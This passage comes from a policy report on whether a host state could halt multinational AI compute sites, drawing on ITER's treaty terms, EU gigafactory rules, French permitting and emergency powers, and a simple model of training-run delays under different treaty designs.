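| October 2036 | Latest date for a unanimous decision to extend it |
| October 2037 | De-activation begins if there is no extension |
| November 2037 | Deadline in the French decree for the first deuterium plasma |
| 2039 | Planned start of deuterium-tritium operation |
| October 2042 | The ITER Agreement expires if there is no extension |
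| January 2043 | CEA's lease of the site ends |

The ITER Agreement runs for 35 years from October 2007, and Article 24 reserves the last five for de-activating the machine. Without an extension, the Members would have to start shutting ITER down in 2037, about two years before they planned to use tritium. They can extend the Agreement by at most ten years. If the last five years still went to de-activation, ITER could run until 2047, which would allow about eight years of deuterium-tritium experiments.

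Each of the seven Members can block an extension, so each has a veto at least as powerful as the regulator's. But France would also have bargaining power. The Members may shorten the de-activation period only if the host state agrees, and each year cut from it would allow another year of experiments. They would probably also need a longer lease from CEA, a French public body, although Euratom would still have to provide the land. If the project had been delayed again by then, they would also need a new deadline from the French government.

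Ministers could take part in all these negotiations without instructing the nuclear regulator. They could also ask for things unrelated to safety, such as money for dismantling or work for French laboratories. The Members could refuse, but would then lose experimental time on a machine they had spent three decades building.

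## What a host regulator could do to a multinational AI compute site

No international organisation like ITER yet owns a data centre for training AI models. Researchers have proposed several, and the European Union is taking bids for large AI sites with public support from more than one government. The plans differ widely in how much power they would leave the host state.

### Plans for shared AI facilities

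Many of the proposals are called "CERN for AI". *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a laboratory on CERN's scale to do ambitious basic research and share the results globally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names CERN, the International Space Station and ITER as models and describes several versions. One would only supply computing power to large research projects, and another would train frontier models, the most capable kind. A host that halted the first version would inconvenience many research groups, while a host that halted the second might affect which country has the best model.

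*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on ITER and CERN, with its own computing power and access to leading developers' models. The project need not be intergovernmental, because it should draw on companies and civil society too. If it were not intergovernmental, it would probably have no immunities, so the host's law would apply to it in full. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied states led by the United States. It also cites a July 2024 press report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI".

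The most specific plan on siting uses a different model: Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) chooses it because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought, a research group, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

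Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding states. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing or deploying a model would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought explains that other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day.

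Forethought's plan treats the main host, the United States, as the main danger. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the centres once AGI existed. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and give each founder a part. The partners could therefore stop the host, whereas at ITER only the host can order a stop on safety grounds. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

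Europe's shared supercomputers are the closest existing match to a multinational AI compute site. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which the Union and participating states pool money, owns or co-owns these machines. It entrusts each one to a hosting entity, which operates it under terms set out in a call for hosts (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Ownership may offer some protection from a host regulator, since the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities bars administrative constraint on Union property unless the Court of Justice authorises it.

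| Facility | Status in December 2026 | Location of the computers | Who has power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, AI Safety Project | Proposals | No agreed site | Depends on the legal form |
| Intelsat for AGI | Proposal | Half in the US, half in other founding states | US for most decisions; all founders have kill switches |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Operating | Participating European states | Joint owner and local hosting entity |
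| EU AI gigafactories | Bidding under way | EU member states | Private consortium, under host and EU law |

### The terms of an EU gigafactory

In EU law, an AI gigafactory is a site large enough to develop and run very large AI models. The Joint Undertaking opened bidding on 30 July 2026. It plans up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, and some sites may cross borders (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Bidding for the larger class closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives 4 February 2027 as the deadline for the smaller class. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that eighteen member states, including France, have signed the joint procurement agreement.

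A finished gigafactory must have computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the existing network, at about 24,000. Each gigafactory should cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, most of it private money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far.

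The public authorities will buy computing time from these sites. EU law also allowed the Joint Undertaking to own part of the computers, but the tender commits it to buying time instead. The Union's purchases may be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. Several governments will therefore support a gigafactory, but they will not own it as ITER's Members own ITER.

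#### Host law and the public vetoes

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires every gigafactory to be in a member state. The Joint Undertaking signs a hosting agreement with the company that leads the consortium. Union law governs the agreement, and the law of the state where the hosting entity is established fills any gaps. Disputes over the agreement go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

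That court clause would be of limited help against a host because it covers the contract between the Joint Undertaking and the consortium. If a French prefect closed the site over a permit, the operator would have to challenge the order in a French administrative court, as any French company would. The regulation gives a gigafactory none of the ITER Organization's immunities, so it has no counterpart to Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, which makes an exception to the Organization's general immunity.

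Governments that pay for a gigafactory can veto a few decisions. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the funding states, must approve major changes of ownership, the removal of critical assets from the EU and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. It must also approve access for users from outside the EU when this might raise security concerns. The consortium otherwise operates autonomously, and none of these approvals is a safety review of a training run.

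EuroHPC JU's bidding rules define control as the capacity to exercise decisive influence and list "veto rights of any kind" among the ways to hold it. The company that leads a consortium must be under European control, so a foreign shareholder with a veto could disqualify it. This test concerns people inside the company, who can offer their consent in exchange for a say in its strategy. A regulator that may refuse only on stated legal grounds has much less ability to bargain in this way.

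The gigafactories also offer little evidence on whether rivals could share a site, because the rules keep most of Europe's rivals out. Large foreign customers may still rent capacity and run their own services on it, which may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) criticises this, since the customers big enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the technology companies Europe wants to depend on less. The site must still screen these customers' users. For a host, such a customer would be another powerful party with an interest in keeping the machines on.

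### What France could do to an AI site today

Neither French nor EU law requires AI sites to hold an operating licence like ITER's. No regulator examines a safety case before a training run begins, and no decree limits the size of a model as ITER's decree limits the amount of tritium on site. To regulate such a site, France would have to use powers it holds for other reasons.

#### Permits

French environmental law regulates potentially dangerous or polluting sites as classified installations, under a separate regime from nuclear installations. It has no category for data centres as such, according to Tennaxia's *Energy challenges for data centers*, so it regulates their equipment. When Telehouse (2023) applied to extend a data centre west of Paris, for example, its backup generators needed authorisation and its buried fuel tanks needed a declaration. An inspector of such a site checks fire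 safety and fuel leaks but has no mandate to ask what the computers are training.

Permitting takes long enough to give the authorities considerable influence before a site opens. Building and environmental permits take two to three years, according to *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’implantation des centres de données*, a report for the French Senate (Chaize, 2026). In the Paris region, operators need a separate state approval, which lets the regional prefect step in before the permit stage (MRAe Île-de-France, 2023). The state's criteria for this approval include the region's development plan, which steers new data centres towards existing business sites (DRIEAT Île-de-France, 2026).

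A law of 26 May 2026 allows the government to give a data centre the status of a project of major national interest. The prefect then handles the building permit application, according to Gossement (2026) in *Centres de données (data centers)*. The same law lets the authorities refuse a building permit because of structural pressure on water supplies. They could use this as a pretext for blocking a site, but it would rarely be convincing, because data centres account for only 0.02% of the water taken for economic activity in France, according to Chaize's report.

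Prefects answer to ministers, unlike the commissioners who decide on ITER's hold points, and the government decides which projects get national-interest status. A French government could therefore put pressure on a shared AI site more easily than it can on ITER.

Prefects can also act against a site after it opens. If an installation runs without a required authorisation, they can order the operator to bring it into compliance and can suspend it in the meantime (Environment Code, quoted by DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the state's environmental office for that region). For breaches of other requirements, they set a deadline for compliance. In an emergency, they can impose whatever measures are needed to prevent serious and imminent danger to health, public safety or the environment (DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes).

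French authorities do not always suspend a site with incomplete paperwork. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has occupied its site at Gravelines since 2012. It received an environmental authorisation in September 2025, and MRAe, the regional environmental authority, describes its building permit application as partly meant to regularise the site. France seems to have let a large domestic operator keep working while it completed its paperwork. It might be less lenient with a foreign operator, and if a shared site's paperwork were incomplete, France could choose whether to suspend operations there.

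#### Electricity

Connecting to the electricity grid is the slowest step, taking five to seven years according to Chaize's report. But the gigafactories are supposed to start work within 18 months of signing their contracts (Quartz, 2026). A French bidder would therefore need a site with a connection already in place or well advanced, or state help to move up the queue.

France's data centres had about 715 MW of installed power in early 2026. If a gigafactory used actual H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, 75,000 of them would need about 53 MW, or 7% of the national total, before counting cooling and other equipment. The 2026 law also charges data centres an extra contribution if they want to draw from the transmission network without a limit on power. A site could avoid the charge by accepting limits, but it would then be agreeing in advance that the grid operator may reduce its power.

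Cutting the power would quickly stop training, as it would stop experiments at ITER. Generators could power the site during a short outage, but their fuel is stored under permits from the same authorities.

#### Data, AI and chips

The strongest legal power over what a site computes probably comes from data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national authority ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. If a training set contained personal data that the operator had no right to use, the French authority could stop the training run until the operator removed the data. The authority is independent of ministers, but it could use this power only over the handling of personal data.

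The European Commission, not the host state, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can ask a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Act does not apply to research and development on a model before its release, although some duties for the largest models begin earlier. It does not expressly empower anyone to halt a training run.

The United States may have more power than the host government over a site's chips. The Commission has letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to supply the gigafactories. The United States could therefore withhold new or replacement chips from a site in France. The tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase, but this will not protect a site that opens before then. France would have more say over chips leaving the country, because EU law requires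 a national licence to export listed technology.

#### Emergency powers

Since 2023 the French Defence Code has let the Council of Ministers requisition goods and services by decree if there is a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. A government that regarded a large AI site as vital in a crisis could use this power to take over its computers. A private consortium would lack the ITER Organization's immunity from requisition, and its computers would be far more useful in a crisis than ITER's unfinished tokamak.

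| French or EU power | Who decides | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit | Prefect, for projects of major national interest | No, but it can block an extension |
| Environmental permit | Prefect | Yes, through the site's equipment |
| Electricity supply | Grid operator, under state rules | Yes, within hours |
| Data protection | Independent national authority | Yes, if the run uses personal data unlawfully |
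| AI Act | European Commission, for general-purpose models | No express power |
| Requisition | Council of Ministers | Yes, and the state could use the computers itself |

### How far the ITER comparison holds

#### Where the harm falls

People in Provence would be the first to breathe any tritium that escaped from ITER, which is a good reason for a French regulator to make the final decision. A data centre also has local effects, such as noise, heat and demand for power, and French permits deal with these. But if someone used an AI model to attack computer systems or design a pathogen, the victims could be anywhere.

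The host's regulator would therefore have no better claim than its partners' regulators to decide whether a model is safe, but only its inspectors would have legal authority at the site. If the partners gave the host sole power to license training runs because France licenses ITER, they would be copying that arrangement even though the reason for it would not apply.

The partners may want a run to continue because they receive its benefits, while its risks fall partly on countries with no share in the project. A host with little to gain from the model might be the most cautious member of the group.

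#### What can leave the country

Unlike ITER's owners, the owners of an AI model can take it home if nobody prevents them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in 27 minutes. To continue training elsewhere, engineers would also need the optimiser's state, the running averages that guide each update. With a common method, this brings the total to about 14 terabytes, which would take just over three hours to transfer.

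Lorries could move the chips within weeks. In ordinary eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kg each, 75,000 H100s would come to roughly 1,200 tonnes, close to the weight of one of ITER's tokamak modules. Finding another building with enough power and cooling would be harder, and might mean waiting years for a grid connection.

The risk of hold-up depends on whether partners have a recent copy of the weights and computers elsewhere. Partners with both could leave a demanding host and lose little. Those with only the weights would still depend on the host, or have to rent capacity from someone else at the market price.

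A host with officials inside an AI site might copy the model as well as halt work on it, a danger that ITER does not have. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights addresses this, since nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. But the chips need the weights in usable form during training, so encryption in storage protects the model less well in the months when a halt would do the most damage.

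#### How long a stop matters

After 2022, ITER had long repairs under way that absorbed the delay from the regulator's refusal, but an AI project would rarely have comparable repairs to do. A training run may last only months, and the chips it uses lose value as better ones come out.

ITER's procedures are also slow compared with an AI training run. The regulator had a year to examine the assembly file. The Director-General normally has two months to answer a follow-up letter, which is half of a 120-day run. Even a provisional suspension, which is limited to three months for ordinary French nuclear installations, could take up most of that run. If a host suspended the run and the partners asked for arbitration on ITER's terms, the planned end date would probably pass before the arbitrators met.

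### A hypothetical halt of 30 days

Suppose a group of states plans a 120-day training run. On day 60, one host orders a halt at every site on its territory, and it lifts the order 30 days later. The engineers have saved their progress, so they lose no finished work. This example uses invented numbers and ignores the time needed to restart.

If the remaining sites can keep working at a share *r* of normal speed during a halt of *h* days, and the run then returns to normal speed, the delay is

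delay = *h* × (1 − *r*)

If all the computers are in the host state, *r* is zero and the run finishes 30 days late. If they are split equally among three states, the other two can supply two-thirds of normal speed, and the run finishes 10 days late. The delay is shorter only if the engineers can continue the run on two sites. If the software needs all three at once, one host can still stop the whole run.

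Spare capacity changes the result. Let each of *n* equal sites have additional chips worth a fraction *s* of its normal capacity. Then

*r* = (*n* − 1)(1 + *s*) / *n*, up to a maximum of 1

With three sites, *s* must be one half to remove the whole delay. The partners would have to buy 50% more chips than the run needs, though they could use the extra chips for other work in normal times. If they put all the chips, including the extra ones, in a single host state, all of them would stand idle during the halt. The extra chips could only help the run catch up afterwards, and it would finish 10 days late.

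| Arrangement | Chips bought, compared with need | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One state, no spare chips | 100% | 30 days |
| One state, spare chips in the same state | 150% | 10 days |
| Three states, no spare chips, run needs all sites | 100% | 30 days |
| Three states, no spare chips, run can continue on two | 100% | 10 days |
| Three states, spare chips at each site | 150% | None |

Splitting the site also adds regulators. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of ordering one such halt during the run, and the halts do not overlap. With one host, the average delay is 10% of 30 days, or 3 days. With three hosts and no spare chips, each halt delays the run by 10 days, so the average is three times 10% of 10 days, which is also 3 days. Splitting alone therefore does not reduce the average delay from honest caution. It does cut the delay each host can threaten to a third, which matters if the fear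 is deliberate pressure. If the run needs all three sites, any halt delays it by the full 30 days, and the average rises to 9 days.

Real plans would spread the risk unevenly. A cross-border gigafactory must have at least one site with 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the tender gives 50,000 as an example for a second. If both sites worked on one run, a 30-day halt at the larger would delay it by 18 days, and one at the smaller by 12. Under the Intelsat plan, a 30-day halt by the United States could delay a run by 15 days. The same halt by any one of the other eight founders could delay it by about two days if they shared the remaining half of the compute equally.

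The tender's figures also give a rough estimate of what a halt would cost. The Union will contribute at most €500 million to a smaller gigafactory, and no more than 17% of the cost of its computing equipment. To receive the full amount, a consortium must therefore spend at least €2.9 billion on equipment. Spread over five years, that is about €49 million a month. A 30-day halt would cost about that much in unused equipment, plus wages, electricity and any sales lost because a model is late.

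The host might also stop the run for a good reason, such as early tests suggesting that the model was dangerous. If all the computers were on its territory, the order would stop the training. If they were split among three states with no spare chips, training would continue at two-thirds speed. With spare chips, training would continue at full speed, so the partners' 50% extra spending on hardware would have made a justified safety order ineffective.

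### Design choices and what they cost

Each protection below makes an abusive stop harder, and most of them make a justified one harder too.

A treaty for an AI site could list the fields in which host law applies, as Article 14 does for ITER. A host that wanted to use its regulator in a trade dispute would then have to claim a safety concern and defend that claim in court. But if negotiators listed only the specific risks they knew about in 2026, the regulator might be powerless against one that appeared in 2028. Broad fields like ITER's avoid this problem but are easier to abuse.

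**An agreed range of inspections.** A ceiling on visits, like ITER's, would limit how often foreign officials come near the model at an AI site. But at ITER's rate of five to ten visits a year, a 120-day run would get only two or three, or perhaps one. The partners could set the number per run instead of per year and keep ITER's exception for anomalies. The regulator should decide what counts as an anomaly, because an operator who decided could keep inspectors out when they were most needed.

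A treaty could make an emergency stop lapse after, say, 10 days unless the host regulator gave written reasons for extending it. In the example above, the site would then lose at most 10 days to an unexplained halt instead of 30. But 10 days might be too few to understand a strange result in a large model, and the operator could use up the time by answering slowly. The deadline should therefore pause while the operator owes the regulator information.

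Arbitration without a timetable, as at ITER, would be too slow for an AI site. The site would need a standing panel whose members already had technical staff and permission to see confidential results. Fast rulings would protect the partners from a host that simply waited. Whether they weakened safety would depend mostly on whether an order to stop a training run stayed in force until the panel decided. Keeping a mistaken order in force would lose some days of training, but if the run resumed, a correct order might take effect too late. For a ruling that takes a week or two, keeping the order in force looks like the better rule.

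A shared AI site could go further than ITER's rule on dismantling costs and make the host pay for any stop that arbitrators later find unjustified. The gigafactory regulation already requires cross-border consortia to settle how liability is divided among their hosting entities, and this clause could be included there. A bill of €49 million a month would discourage casual threats, but it would also discourage a regulator who was 70% sure of a serious danger from acting. Requiring compensation only for stops made in bad faith would keep some of the deterrent while causing much less hesitation over suspected dangers.

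**Immunity and split keys.** International status like ITER's would protect the computers from requisition, and splitting the encryption keys would make the stored model harder to take. Both measures guard against seizure but could leave the regulator's power to order a stop intact. After an accident, immunity might leave people harmed by the model with no court able to hear their case, and split keys would mean that inspectors who needed to examine the weights quickly first had to persuade two-thirds of the founders.

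**Joint regulators.** The partners could let the host stop a run for a few days and require a panel of several countries' regulators to approve any extension of the stop. CERN's two host states already certify its safety rules together, though much more slowly. A joint panel would prevent one government from holding up the project for long. However, its members would come from countries that wanted the finished model, and they might outvote a host that was right. The panel could reduce this risk by requiring a majority vote to restart the run rather than to keep it stopped.

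Giving every founder a kill switch goes furthest in the other direction. If each of nine founders independently had a 2% chance of stopping a given run for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The project would be better protected against the main host but more exposed to everyone else. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a technology whose failures could cross borders, but the founders would then need a rule for switching back on.

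Spreading the work across several sites gives the partners the most dependable protection, because it works even if a host ignores the treaty. As the example showed, it can also defeat a justified stop. The treaty could address this by making the scope of an order depend on the reason for it. If a regulator closed a site over a fire risk or a water shortage, the partners could move the work to other countries. If the concern was the model itself, the order would apply at every site until the joint panel had ruled. Some orders would be hard to classify, such as one about a security breach at a single building that might have exposed the model's weights. The treaty would have to let the regulator treat doubtful cases as concerning the model, and rely on the panel to correct any mistakes within days.
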